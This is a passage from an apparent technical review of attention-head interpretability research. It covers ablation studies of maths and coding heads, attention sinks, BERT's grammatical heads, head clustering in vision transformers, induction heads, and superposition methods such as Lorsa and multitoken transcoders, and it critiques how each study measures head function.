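$$\hat x = \arg\min_x \;\frac{1}{2M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Big(y_m - \beta_0 - \sum_j \Phi_{mj}\,x_j\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |x_j|$$

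$M$ is the number of runs and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The task depends on the heads with the most negative $\hat x_j$. In one comparison, removing the five heads chosen this way lowered the GSM8K score by 48.4 points, while removing the five heads with the largest drops when removed individually lowered it by 47.9.

The method isn't suited to finding heads that duplicate each other. Each of the 100 runs removes 2% of the heads, so any two particular heads are missing together in an average of 0.04 runs. If they cover for each other, the data will almost never show it. A slower search, which removed the most important head and then retested all the others, reached a loss of 55.4 points. Some of the difference may come from backup heads that became visible only after the first removals.

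The study also includes some of the comparisons from the procedure above for Llama 3.1 8B. Removing five random heads lowered the GSM8K score by 6.0 points, with a standard deviation of 5.8, and hardly affected simple arithmetic. Replacing the outputs of the top five maths heads with their means lowered the score by 36.3 points, compared with 40.6 for replacing them with zeros, so the losses don't depend much on the type of ablation. Keeping the task-specific heads and removing most of the others gave poor results in preliminary tests, so these heads are necessary but not sufficient.

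The random heads came from the whole model, but the five maths heads on one list are all in layers 12 to 16 of 32 (counting from zero). The comparison therefore doesn't rule out that removing any five heads from those layers would have done similar damage. The results of removing heads one at a time make this unlikely. Removing L16H21 and L15H13 caused the largest drops, followed by heads in layers 13, 1 and 0, so every other head in layers 15 and 16 mattered less than these five. The top two heads don't seem to duplicate each other, since Bair and colleagues cite earlier research in which L16H21 attended to the first number in a calculation and L15H13 to the second.

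Removing L1H29 from the same model lowers accuracy on GSM8K from 78.5 to 1.2, far more than removing the five maths heads does. It also lowers the score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, by 49 points, and the model often repeats a single sentence. Without the control tests, L1H29 would have looked like the most important maths head in the model. Bair and colleagues call such heads universal and exclude them from their lists. Nearly all universal heads are in the first two layers.

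An average over control tests can hide a large drop on one of them. Removing the programming heads of Qwen 2.5 7B lowers the average of the four tests by 3.7 points, but it lowers the HellaSwag score by 9.1 points and the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by only 0.6.

### When removing heads helps

Michel and colleagues found a few heads whose removal improved translations. For a given task, *Causal Head Gating* (2025) classifies such heads as interfering and the others as facilitating or irrelevant.

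Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, searched for interfering heads in three models with about three billion parameters each. They removed each head alone, took the ten whose removal helped most, and then tried removing every set of one, two or three of those ten, 175 sets in all. They measured the best set on examples not used in the search. Accuracy rose in all 12 combinations of model and task. The largest gain was in SmolLM3, from 70.4% to 83.5% on arithmetic. Many of the other gains were small. For example, SmolLM3 gained 1.6 points on a set of 500 programming problems, or eight more correct answers.

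Their explanation for how training can produce such heads uses two tasks that share an input $U$, which is 1 or −1. The right answer to task A doesn't depend on $U$, while the right answer to task B contains $aU$. If the model gives $U$ the same weight $w$ in both tasks, the squared errors from this input are

$$\text{error}_A = w^2, \qquad \text{error}_B = (a-w)^2.$$

The sum is smallest at $w = a/2$, where each error is $a^2/4$. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, in their simplified attention model, training concentrates this compromise in particular heads. Removing those heads sets $w$ to zero, which eliminates the error on task A and quadruples the error on task B to $a^2$. The researchers don't claim that this mechanism caused the gains in the language models.

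Gains and losses from removing individual heads can also cancel out when the whole layer is removed, so a map of single-head removals should show them in different colours.

### Lesions made of many heads

Some functions fail only when many heads are removed. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* looked for sets of heads whose removal makes a model talk like a person with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. Speech is halting and fragmentary in Broca's aphasia, and fluent but with little content in Wernicke's. The study asked 11 models to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a sandwich. It judged the answers with a classifier trained on transcripts of patients and healthy speakers, and on garbled model output.

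The search first removed each head alone and ranked the heads by how aphasic the classifier scored the result. It then removed the top two together, the top three and so on, until the probability of the target type passed 0.5. Finally, it restored every head it could without the probability falling below 0.5. The search succeeded in 54 of 66 combinations of model, task and target. Four of the resulting lesions consist of a single head, and the other 50 contain between four and 578 heads.

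In these 50 lesions, removing any one head alone didn't produce the impairment, and leaving almost any one in place prevented it. Copies would produce this pattern in the four-head example, since removing one head has no effect and keeping one is enough. But according to the study, both results follow "largely by construction". The search goes beyond one head only if no single head passes the threshold, and it ends when it can't drop any more heads from the lesion, so a lesion that meets these conditions will show the pattern whatever its heads do.

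Another test gives evidence against the heads being copies of one another. The study inserted one head's normal output while the model read the prompt and left the rest of the lesion in place. For a median of 83% of the heads in a lesion, the answer then no longer met the target, so the impairment counted as undone. But the classifier labelled 80% of the resulting answers as garbled and only 13% as healthy speech. If the heads were copies, restoring one should have brought back a normal answer.

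The single-head maps used to choose these lesions can be almost blank. In Llama-2-13B-chat, 1,305 of the 1,600 single removals left the Cinderella story unchanged word for word, compared with only one of 336 in Qwen3.5-2B. Heads without an effect tie in the ranking, and the search adds tied heads in order from the first layer upwards. One set for Llama-2-7B-chat had grown to 740 heads, more than 560 of them tied, before the search reduced it to 276. A map of such a lesion could therefore show bands in the early layers that come from the sorting order.

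The study also tested single layers in seven of the models by removing each head alone and then up to 12 of a layer's top heads together. Removing heads from one layer produced the intended impairment in eight of 42 settings, compared with 38 for sets drawn from the whole model. In at least four of the eight, removing a single head was enough. The impairments therefore usually required removing heads from several layers. However, the test included removing entire layers only in Pythia-1B, which has eight heads per layer, so it provides little evidence about the effect of removing whole layers in the larger models.

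The lesions did broad damage on control tasks. The impaired models answered a median of four out of 15 short language questions correctly, compared with 8.5 for the intact models. On other prompts, lesions meant to produce Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia produced the intended type in only one of 184 answers. It would therefore be wrong to call the lesioned heads "Broca heads" or "Wernicke heads".

Even heads that pass stricter tests may not perform the functions they are named for. Quirke (2026), in *Ablation-Reversible Heads Don't Transfer*, examined heads in three models with seven to eight billion parameters. Removing these heads harmed a computation such as addition, restoring them repaired it, and a linear probe could read the relevant information from their outputs. Yet when Quirke patched the outputs into a different prompt, the computation often did not transfer. Removal can show that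 a model needs a head for a task, but the head may only support a computation performed by other parts of the model.

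## What studies have found: whole layers, single heads and mixtures

The attention sink comes closest to a head-agnostic pattern. In the later layers of several language models, most heads concentrate their attention on a single token. Induction and the tracking of grammatical relations are largely head-specific. In many other results, the important heads cluster at certain depths but don't make up whole layers. However, the studies use very different scores, so some of the differences between their results come from how they measured them.

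### Attention sinks

Ermakov (2026), in *Pattern-Based Matrix Analysis Under Permutations*, sorted the attention patterns of three language models by shape. A mask $M$ describes each shape, with a 1 in every cell where the shape allows attention and a 0 elsewhere. Before comparing a head's attention weights with a mask, the method puts the tokens in the order that fits the mask best. The score for the reordered weights $A$ is

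$$s_M = \frac{\sum_{M_{ij}=0} A_{ij}^2}{(1-\rho_M)^{3/2}\,\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^2}$$

where $\rho_M$ is the fraction of cells that the mask allows. A low score means a good fit. The factor with $\rho_M$ keeps large masks from scoring well merely because they cover more cells.

Ermakov labelled each head with whichever of nine masks fitted it best. The masks included bands along the diagonal, square blocks and an arrowhead. The arrowhead allows attention only in one row, one column and the diagonal. It matches an attention sink because every token can attend to the token in the allowed column.

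The table shows how often the arrowhead was the best fit on 20 passages of 512 tokens, counting each head once per passage. In all three models, block labels dominate the first three or four layers and arrowheads dominate the rest, except in the last two layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, where blocks dominate again. The last column gives the share we would expect if every head in the arrowhead layers had the arrowhead label and no other head did.

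| Model | Layers × heads | Arrowhead share | Expected with complete bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12 × 12 | 69% | 67–75% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24 × 14 | 67% | 75–79% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 × 28 | 80% | 86–89% |

The share for GPT-2 is compatible with complete layer bands. In the arrowhead layers of the Qwen models, at least 10% of the labels in the smaller model and 7% in the larger one must be something other than the sink. The sink is therefore close to head-agnostic in these layers, with some exceptions.

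A simpler score, attention to the first token, would have missed the bands on some texts, because the sink in Qwen2.5-7B was not the first token on five of the 20 passages. With the tokens in their original order, fewer than 2% of the heads on those five passages had the arrowhead label. After reordering, the share was between 77% and 83% on every passage.

A head with this label can still attend to other tokens. The score squares the attention weights, so one large weight counts far more than many small ones. Suppose a token gives 20% of its attention to the sink and spreads the other 80% evenly over 400 tokens. The sink then accounts for 96% of the sum of squared weights, and the head looks like an almost pure sink head. Two heads with the same label could use the remaining 80% for different purposes.

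### Similar heads with different jobs in BERT

The observation that heads in the same layer behave alike is older than the work on sinks. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, ran BERT on 1,000 excerpts from Wikipedia and compared all pairs of its 144 heads. For two heads with attention weights $p$ and $q$ at a given token, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

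$$JS(p,q) = \tfrac12 \sum_j p_j \ln\frac{p_j}{m_j} + \tfrac12 \sum_j q_j \ln\frac{q_j}{m_j}, \qquad m_j = \frac{p_j+q_j}{2}$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence between two heads is zero if they distribute their attention identically and $\ln 2$, its maximum, if they attend to entirely different tokens. Clark and colleagues added up the divergences over all tokens and plotted the heads so that similar ones lay close together. Heads in the same layer were often neighbours. The researchers suggest that dropout on the attention weights may have encouraged this redundancy.

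But the same paper found heads with distinct grammatical functions. For each word, the test checks whether the word a head attends to most is the grammatically related one. The table lists four heads from layer 8, each the best of all 144 at one relation. The baseline always picks the word a fixed distance away, using whichever distance works best.

| Head | Relation | Accuracy | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
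| 8-11 | Determiner to its noun ("the" to "cat") | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| 8-10 | Direct object to its verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| 8-2 | Subject to its verb | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| 8-1 | Clause to the verb that introduces it | 48.8% | 12.4% |

No head did well at grammar in general. Across all relations, the best head scored 34.5%, compared with 26.3% for always choosing the next word.

Heads in one layer can be both similar and specialised, and much of the similarity may come from a sink. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of BERT's attention goes to the separator token, which marks the end of a passage. If two heads each give that token 60% of their attention, their divergence can be at most 40% of the maximum, even if they attend to no other token in common. The distance between the heads would then be small although their functions differ.

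In head 8-10, for example, direct objects attend to their verbs, but words that aren't nouns mostly attend to the separator. Clark and colleagues suspect that heads attend to the separator when their function doesn't apply. They supported this with gradients, which estimate how much a small change in an attention weight would alter the model's output. From layer 5 onwards, the gradients for attention to the separator were very small, so giving it slightly more or less attention would hardly change the output. If the explanation is right, a band of sink heads shows what the heads do when their functions don't apply, and the layer may still contain many separate functions.

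Attention to neighbouring tokens was more clearly head-specific. Four heads gave more than half of their attention to the previous token, one each in layers 2, 4, 7 and 8. Five gave more than half to the next token, two in layer 2 and one each in layers 1, 3 and 6. At most two of the 12 heads in any layer passed the threshold for a given direction.

### Early and late heads in image models

Image transformers also show large differences between early and late layers. *Interpretability-Guided Soft Pruning of Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Książek, Suszyński and colleagues, 2026) examines two versions of DINOv2, a model that learns from images without labels. Both versions have 12 layers, with six heads per layer in the smaller one and 12 in the larger. Both process an image as a set of patches, plus one token that collects information about the whole image.

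For head $h$ and image $i$, let $m_i^h$ be the largest share of attention that the extra token gives to any single patch. The similarity of two heads is the correlation of these values over 50,000 images:

$$S_{h,h'} = \text{corr}_i\left(m_i^h,\; m_i^{h'}\right)$$

Książek and colleagues then grouped similar heads into clusters. With two clusters, the smaller model split roughly into the first eight layers and the last four. Nearly all heads in the final two layers belonged to the same cluster. The researchers varied the number of clusters and the set of images, and the first layer's heads stayed together in all but one of the clusterings.

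A few heads did not match their layer, so describing the models by layer alone would miss them. For example, head 3 in the smaller model's last layer and head 6 in the larger model's last layer both resembled heads from much earlier layers.

These clusters are weak evidence of function, because the score records only the height of the attention peak, not its location. A head that attends to a dog's ear and one that attends to the grass behind it will look similar if their peaks rise and fall on the same images. Correlation is also unaffected by the overall level, so a head whose peaks are always half as high as another's counts as identical to it.

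The sharp division between early and late layers is also partly due to the method, because an algorithm that must produce two clusters will split even a gradual transition. A separate analysis reduced each head to a point on a plane. The average position of a layer's heads generally lay between the averages of the layers before and after it, which suggests a gradual change with depth. However, the plane captured only 18.8% of the variation between heads in the smaller model and 14.1% in the larger one.

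### The same tokens, but not the same number

Agreement between heads can depend on which property one measures. *ProxyAttn* found that heads in all layers except the first give most of their attention to the same tokens, but differ in how many of those tokens they use. It ranked the tokens by their average attention across heads. All heads gave high weights to the top-ranked tokens, but some used almost nothing else, while others also used many lower-ranked tokens.

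Sink tokens account for only part of the agreement. When the researchers removed them and rescaled the remaining attention, the heads still overlapped substantially. Both observations come from one kind of test, in which the model must find a single fact in about 8,000 tokens of text, and the heads might overlap less on other tasks.

The method built on these observations tests them by intervention. It saves computation by letting each head attend only to selected blocks of a long text:

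1. Average the queries and the keys of a group of heads and compute a single attention pattern from them, the proxy.
2. Rank the blocks of text by the highest proxy weight in each block.
3. Estimate for each head how many blocks it needs to cover a set share of its attention, such as 95%.
4. Let each head compute its own attention within that number of top-ranked blocks.

Suppose two heads use the same ranking of four blocks. A head that divides its attention 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 among them reaches 95% after two blocks, but one that divides it 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 needs all four.

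If the heads in a layer relied on different parts of the text, a shared ranking would exclude parts that some of them use. In Llama 3.1 8B, one proxy was enough for all 32 heads of a layer. The model averaged 90.2 on RULER, a set of long-text tests, compared with 89.5 with full attention, while skipping about 69% of the attention computation. The 70B version, which has 64 heads per layer, scored 62.2 on the longest texts with one proxy, compared with 65.0 with full attention.

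The evidence for Qwen2.5-7B is weaker because it needed about four proxies per layer, the largest number in the experiment. Its 28 query heads form four groups of seven, each with shared keys, so four proxies is one per group. The heads within a group may agree on what matters, but the result doesn't show that the whole layer does.

Even in Llama, heads in the same layer can share preferred blocks of text but attend to different words within them. A map of preferred text regions would show bands, while a map of how many tokens each head uses would be uneven within layers. The bands would show that the heads attend to the same regions, but not that they do the same thing.

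### Induction heads at every depth

Using the induction score, Luger and colleagues found induction heads at all depths of Claude Haiku 3.5, so knowing the layer is little help in locating them. Literal copying is more typical of the early layers. Some heads in later layers match more loosely, for example by pairing the first item of one list with the first item of another, or "aunt" with "uncle".

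To see where the looseness arises, the researchers analysed the rhyming head, which attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", by describing the model's internal vectors as combinations of features, directions that each represent a recognisable property. The strongest feature was an "-ea" sound at the end of a line on the query side and a line break after an "ee" sound on the key side. The value-output part reads "the current token is a line break" and writes "the next token is a line break", just as in literal induction, so the looseness is confined to the query-key part.

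A score based on $W_O W_V$ should group literal and loose induction heads together, since both copy what they attend to, but the induction score separates them because it counts only literal repetition.

Another head in the same model shows that a head can have its own function even though all heads in its layer read the same residual stream. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences, each claiming that five named cities are in the same country when one of them is not. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name more to the foreign city than to any of the others, compared with 20% expected by chance.

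The head's own matrices cause this. In the residual stream, the vectors of a country and its cities point in somewhat similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. After the head turns the country into a query and the cities into keys, the average falls to −0.47 for the country's own cities and is close to zero for foreign ones. The head therefore attends less to the country's own cities, which leaves more attention for the foreign one.

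The head's behaviour was less clear-cut on ordinary text, and the researchers think they have found only part of what it does. They tested only this head with the sentences, so the result shows that it can pick out the foreign city but doesn't rule out that neighbouring heads can too.

Researchers have found similar cases using causal scores, which relate more directly to the model's answers, such as the function-vector heads and the five heads that Llama 3.1 8B depends on for school maths.

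### How heads grow apart in training

Heads in the same layer have the same design and receive the same input, but they end up with different functions partly because their weights start at different random values. If two heads started with identical weights, training would change them in the same way at every step and they would remain identical, unless something random such as dropout separated them.

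Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, followed this process in a small language model with two layers of attention heads and no feed-forward networks. Their score measures how precisely a head's weights must be set. Let $\text{vol}(t)$ be the volume of weight settings, close to the head's current ones, that change the model's loss by less than $t$ while all other weights stay fixed. The refined local learning coefficient is

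$$\lambda = -\lim_{t \to 0} \log_2 \frac{\text{vol}(t/2)}{\text{vol}(t)}.$$

For a single weight $w$ whose best value is zero, the permitted range is $|w| < \sqrt t$ if the loss grows as $w^2$. Halving $t$ divides this range by $\sqrt 2$, so $\lambda$ is 1/2. If the loss grows as $w^4$, it is flatter near zero and $\lambda$ is 1/4. A weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to $\lambda$. A high coefficient therefore means that the loss depends on much of the head's detail.

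The volume is impractical to compute for a real head. The researchers instead make many small random changes to the head's weights and measure how much they raise the loss on average:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left[\text{mean}_{w}\,\ell(w) - \ell(w^*)\right]$$

Here $w^*$ stands for the current weights, $w$ for the changed ones, $\ell$ for the loss, $n$ for the number of texts and $\beta$ for a scaling constant.

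The heads had similar curves at the start of training and then separated. Wang and colleagues grouped the curves with a clustering algorithm and, independently, classified the heads by behaviour. The groups matched the behavioural types: heads that attend to the previous token, heads that attend to the current token, induction heads and "multigram" heads. Multigram heads help predict common token sequences that the model has memorised, typically three or four tokens long.

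Among the second-layer heads, the induction heads had low coefficients, and the heads that had memorised more sequences had higher ones. This makes sense because induction heads apply one rule, "copy what came next last time", to many cases, whereas each memorised sequence requires more detail in the weights.

Some heads also changed function during training. After 8,500 training steps, heads that would later do induction or attend to the previous token still helped to predict simple multigrams. A head map of multigram prediction might therefore show a broad pattern early in training and a few isolated cells at the end.

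Heads of the same type can diverge further. The second layer has two induction heads whose coefficients were nearly identical at the end of training. When the researchers measured the loss only on program code, one head had a clearly higher coefficient. The two heads also differed under ablation. Removing the head with the higher coefficient did the most damage in passages with punctuation and special characters, while the damage from removing the other was less tied to syntax. A head map computed on general text could easily give the two heads equal scores.

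The link to code doesn't prove that code in the training data caused the difference, since the researchers didn't train a comparison model without it. The theory behind the estimates also assumes that the weights are at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training. Wang and colleagues trust the order of the estimates more than their exact values. Heads may also specialise differently in a model this small, with no feed-forward networks to do some of the computation, than in a large one.

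### A search that starts with layers

Some functions fall between the two ends of the scale, with their important heads gathered at certain depths. Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025), in *K-MSHC*, report such patterns for three tasks in Gemma-9B: recognising grammatical errors (such as "that actresses"), checking sums, and checking short word problems.

The grammar heads were mainly in early layers. Word problems relied on both early and late layers, and the heads for checking sums were spread more widely. Each task had a few "super-heads" that the other tasks hardly used. Grammar and sums shared many heads of lesser importance, while sums and word problems shared more of the consistently critical ones.

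The score $S$ behind these results is the accuracy of a linear probe applied to a model with some heads removed. The method runs the ablated model, takes its final vector for each example and reduces that vector to at most five numbers. It then trains the probe to tell correct examples from incorrect ones using those numbers. $S$ does not measure the accuracy of the model's own answers.

With $\mathcal M$ for the full set of heads and $\mathcal B$ for a reduced set that serves as the baseline, a circuit $\mathcal H$ must satisfy

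$$S\big((\mathcal M \setminus \mathcal H) \cup \mathcal H'\big) \;\ge\; S(\mathcal B) + \epsilon\,\big[S(\mathcal M) - S(\mathcal B)\big]$$

for every choice of $K$ heads $\mathcal H'$ from the circuit. The experiments use $K = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.25$. In words, after removing the whole circuit, putting back any ten of its heads must bring accuracy at least a quarter of the way from the baseline to the intact model.

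This condition alone doesn't identify important heads. Any set of exactly ten heads meets it, because putting back all ten restores the intact model. The definition must also require that the model do poorly without the circuit, which Chowdhary and colleagues list as a separate property. Even then, a circuit of more than ten heads is redundant by definition, since any ten of them are enough. The method therefore searches for groups of partly interchangeable heads, which is an odd basis for calling particular heads critical.

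The search may also contribute to the pattern across layers. It first removes five adjacent layers at a time and keeps only the layers where this does the most harm. It then looks for individual heads only in those layers. A layer's score is the smallest effect among the groups of five that include it. A layer in the middle of the model belongs to five groups, but the first and last layers belong to only one each. The smallest of five values tends to be lower than a single value, which gives the layers at both ends an advantage. Researchers could check how much of the early-layer pattern for grammar, and of the early-and-late pattern for word problems, remains without this advantage.

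The arithmetic tasks have a shortcut too. Every wrong answer is about half or one and a half times the right one. For "1338 + 88", the two options are 1,426 and 2,139. A rough estimate is enough to tell them apart, so the heads for "checking sums" may not compute sums.

The eight reasoning functions that Ma and colleagues mapped are another mixed case. Each function involves relatively few heads, and these are more common at some depths than at others. Because the probe also receives the layer's average, heads in the same layer may differ more than they appear to in the maps.

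### Choosing by head or by layer

If most layers contain both important and replaceable heads, selecting heads individually should work better than treating all the heads in a layer alike. Tan and colleagues' results for Qwen3-1.7B support the premise for retrieval from long texts, with an average Gini coefficient of 0.622 within layers. If a fraction $f$ of a layer's heads had equal effects and the others had none, the coefficient would be $1 - f$. A value of 0.622 therefore means the effects are as uneven as in a layer where 38% of the heads share the whole effect equally, which is far from both an even spread across all heads and concentration in a single head.

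Książek and colleagues compared the two approaches in DINOv2. Their method, SAPER, learns a score for each head while training the model for image classification, then keeps only the highest-scoring heads. The comparison method, RAPTOR, replaces the model's layers with a few complete blocks and runs each one repeatedly. In both methods, the reduced model learns to imitate the original. The table gives the accuracy of the larger version, which starts with 144 heads, on two sets of images.

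| Heads kept | ImageNet, whole blocks | ImageNet, single heads | CIFAR-100, whole blocks | CIFAR-100, single heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 81.2% | 80.6% | 89.0% | 89.7% |
| 36 | 83.0% | 81.3% | 90.5% | 90.3% |
| 48 | 83.2% | 82.0% | 90.9% | 91.4% |

Choosing single heads instead of whole blocks did not consistently improve accuracy. Whole blocks did better on ImageNet at all three sizes. On CIFAR-100, single heads did better with 24 and 48 heads but slightly worse with 36, although the paper claims an advantage at every size.

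The gain from selecting heads individually was in computation. With 24 heads, the model with selected heads needed 32 billion operations, compared with 46 billion for the original and 62 billion for the model built from blocks. The block model saves memory instead, because it stores each block once and reuses it. It had 20 million parameters, compared with 63 million for the model with selected heads.

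Selecting single heads also allows a model to have far fewer of them. A model built from at least two blocks of 12 heads has at least 24, but SAPER could reduce the model to six. With six heads, the model still classified 73% of the ImageNet images correctly, compared with 84% for the original.

The other 138 heads may still have contributed to the original model. SAPER left the attention weights of the remaining heads unchanged but retrained other parts of the network, which could then adapt to the removal. An ablation without retraining would better test what the original model depends on. The comparison also doesn't isolate the choice between heads and layers, because only RAPTOR reuses its blocks. A direct test would remove the same number of heads from two copies of a model, as complete layers in one and individually in the other, and retrain both in the same way.

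The 24 heads that SAPER kept in one example form a mixed pattern. They were more often in the deeper layers, especially in the smaller model, but some responded to edges, others to an object's overall shape, and a few to single patches. On the plane that showed the gradual change from layer to layer, they were scattered across the whole range.

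## When several heads share one function

A head map can mislead even if every score on it is correct, because the model's functions may not correspond to individual heads. Under attention superposition, several heads share one function and each also contributes to others, so a layer can hold more functions than it has heads. One function can then produce weak scores across a whole layer, and one head can appear on the maps of unrelated functions.

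### Four functions in two heads

A small construction shows how this could work. It follows a toy model from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Suppose each function $k$ would ideally have its own head, with attention pattern $A_k$ and value-output matrix $W_k$. There are four functions but only two heads, so head $h$ mixes all four with weights $m_{hk}$:

$$A^{h} = \sum_k m_{hk}\,A_k, \qquad W^{h} = \sum_k m_{hk}\,W_k$$

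Every weight has the size $1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.71, and only the signs differ. In heads 1 and 2, function 1 has the signs + and +, function 2 has + and −, function 3 has − and −, and function 4 has − and +. Now let only function 1 be active, and suppose each matrix $W_k$ would respond to the attended token by adding 1 to an output reserved for function $k$. The heads then write the following:

| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 |
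|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Head 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Negative values set to zero | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The errors in outputs 2 and 4 cancel, and a later step that sets negative numbers to zero removes the error in output 3. The result is the same as if function 1 had its own head, and the other three functions work in the same way. But functions 1 and 3 would cancel each other if both were active, so the scheme works only for functions that are rarely active together.

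On a head map for function 1, each head scores 0.5, so the map shows an even band half as bright as a function with its own head. In a layer of 32 heads, the same scheme can store 64 functions, and each head contributes 1/32, or about 0.03, to each function. Measurement noise can easily hide a band this faint, and the maps of all 64 functions would look the same.

Anthropic's version learned its weights in training and fitted five functions into two heads. Signs of superposition mostly disappeared when the value-output matrices were dense instead of sparse (mostly zeros). The construction suggests this happened because dense matrices would write to each other's outputs, and the clean-up step would no longer work.

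The toy model allows negative attention weights, which real heads can't have. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) found heads sharing a function under ordinary softmax attention, in a small three-head model trained on two tasks. Each head contributed to both tasks, and one head's contributions to the two tasks had opposite signs.

Toy models are easy to misread, though. According to *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), the researchers who suggested the idea in 2023 thought they had a toy example but later decided it didn't quite qualify. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* warns that a model may not use the units that seem natural to the researcher. If the researcher's list of functions is wrong, heads can look mixed when they aren't.

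### Heads that agree only on average

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found possible signs of superposition in a transformer with two layers of eight heads and no feed-forward networks. Each input shows two labeled handwritten characters, followed by a third that the model must label. The characters come from 12,800 classes. By the end of training, the heads in layer 2 attend from the third character to the label it had during training, even if the input pairs that label with a different character.

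On average, all eight heads do this about equally well, and their attention to the right label levels off at around 0.8. A head map of this score would have a clear layer band. But on individual inputs, one head may attend strongly to the right label when another doesn't.

Singh and colleagues then changed the temperature $T$ of single heads, which divides the query-key match $s_{ij}$:

$$A_{ij} \propto \exp\left(s_{ij}/T\right).$$

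Lowering $T$ sharpens the head's attention. For example, if a head gives 0.8 of its attention to the right label and 0.2 to the wrong one, halving $T$ would change these weights to 0.94 and 0.06.

Lowering a head's temperature improved its performance when the other seven heads were removed, but often made the model worse when all eight were active. This may explain why training hadn't already sharpened the head. Singh and colleagues take the result as preliminary evidence that the heads work together to store thousands of character-label associations in eight heads of only eight dimensions each, though they call this suggestion somewhat speculative.

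The test does show that the heads' effects don't simply add up, but superposition isn't needed to explain this. The heads may all do the same task but make different errors, so that when one is wrong, the others can outweigh it. Sharpening one head would strengthen its output when it is wrong, making it harder for the others to outweigh. This explanation fits another experiment, in which the researchers kept a single layer-2 head and forced its attention towards the right label. The model's accuracy rose almost exactly in step with that attention. Each head can therefore copy a label on its own, and the heads differ in where they attend.

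### Low-rank sparse attention

If heads aren't the right units, researchers can instead look for recurring directions in a layer's output. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) does this with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild each output vector from a few such directions, called features. One feature is active in questions that begin with "Which". Several heads in layer 1 compute it by moving information from the word "Which" to later tokens.

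A sparse autoencoder doesn't attend to anything itself, so it can't show how the heads' attention combines. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, instead replace the whole attention part of a layer with many small heads, which I will call units here to keep them apart from the original heads. The method, Lorsa, works as follows:

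1. Give the replacement the same input as the original layer. For Pythia-160M, it has about 6,000 units in place of 12 heads.
2. Let each unit read one direction of the residual stream and write one direction. With reading vector $w_v^u$, unit $u$ has the activation $z_i^u = \sum_j A_{ij}^u\,(w_v^u \cdot x_j)$ at token $i$.
3. Keep only the 64 units with the largest activations at each token, and add up their outputs $z_i^u w_o^u$, where $w_o^u$ is the writing vector.
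4. Train the replacement to match the original layer's output.

The units can be very specific. For the prompt "36+62=" in Llama-3.1-8B, one unit responds when the first number is from 27 to 43, another when it ends in 4, 5 or 6, and a third when it ends in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions.

He and colleagues estimated how much each original head of Pythia-160M contributes to each unit, then counted the fewest heads that together supply more than 90% of the unit. In the main text, they report that about 25% of units are spread over several heads. In the appendix, the share is about half, with a quarter of all units drawing on two heads, an eighth on three and another eighth on more. The 25% may refer only to units that draw on exactly two heads. The count also depends on the 90% threshold, since a unit that gets 85% from one head and 15% from another counts as shared.

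A head map can understate a head's role in a shared function. In Pythia-160M, the unit that does induction for the word "you" draws almost equally on heads L5H0 and L5H7. But when He and colleagues measured how much each head contributes to induction, L5H0 scored 4.00 and L5H7 only 0.62. From those scores, a reader would call L5H0 the induction head and might ignore L5H7.

The replacement leaves 11% to 12% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained, depending on how the researchers set up the attention weights. Most units are inactive, and the units aren't fully independent because groups of 64 share their query and key weights. The method works on one layer at a time, so it can't find functions shared between layers. Luger and colleagues add that units with a single output direction split functions such as induction into many pieces. For example, Lorsa has separate induction units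 for "ve", last names and abbreviations. The share of units spread over several heads is therefore not the same as the share of functions spread over several heads.

### Multitoken transcoders

Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, a 2025 report on preliminary work at Anthropic, keep the original attention patterns but let each feature combine them in its own way. Their multitoken transcoder has three steps:

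1. An encoder reads the residual stream at each token $j$ and computes how active each feature $k$ is there, $f_k(x_j)$.
2. Each feature has a head loading vector, with one number $\lambda_{kh}$ for each head of the original layer. These numbers combine the heads' attention patterns into a pattern for that feature, which moves its activation to other tokens.
3. A decoder multiplies the moved activations by each feature's output vector $d_k$ and adds up the results.

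Apart from constant terms, the predicted output at token $i$ is

$$\hat a_i = \sum_k d_k \sum_j \Big(\sum_h \lambda_{kh}\,A_{ij}^{h}\Big) f_k(x_j).$$

Training minimises the error of this prediction while keeping few features active. In a layer of four heads, a feature with loadings of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0 would use the average of the first two heads' patterns.

Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model and compared them with a version that restricts each feature to one head. At equal error, the restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active features. Its features also attended between seemingly unrelated tokens more often. They call these results a "moderate update" towards attention superposition.

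The comparison favours the unrestricted version, because it can always match the restricted one by setting all but one loading to zero. We should therefore expect some improvement, although a factor of two to four is large. But redundant heads could also produce an improvement, since averaging the attention patterns of two imperfect copies may describe the function better than either pattern alone.

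The factor also doesn't measure how closely either version reproduces the layer, since it only compares them at equal error. The method takes its attention patterns from the original heads, so it can't explain why those heads attend where they do.

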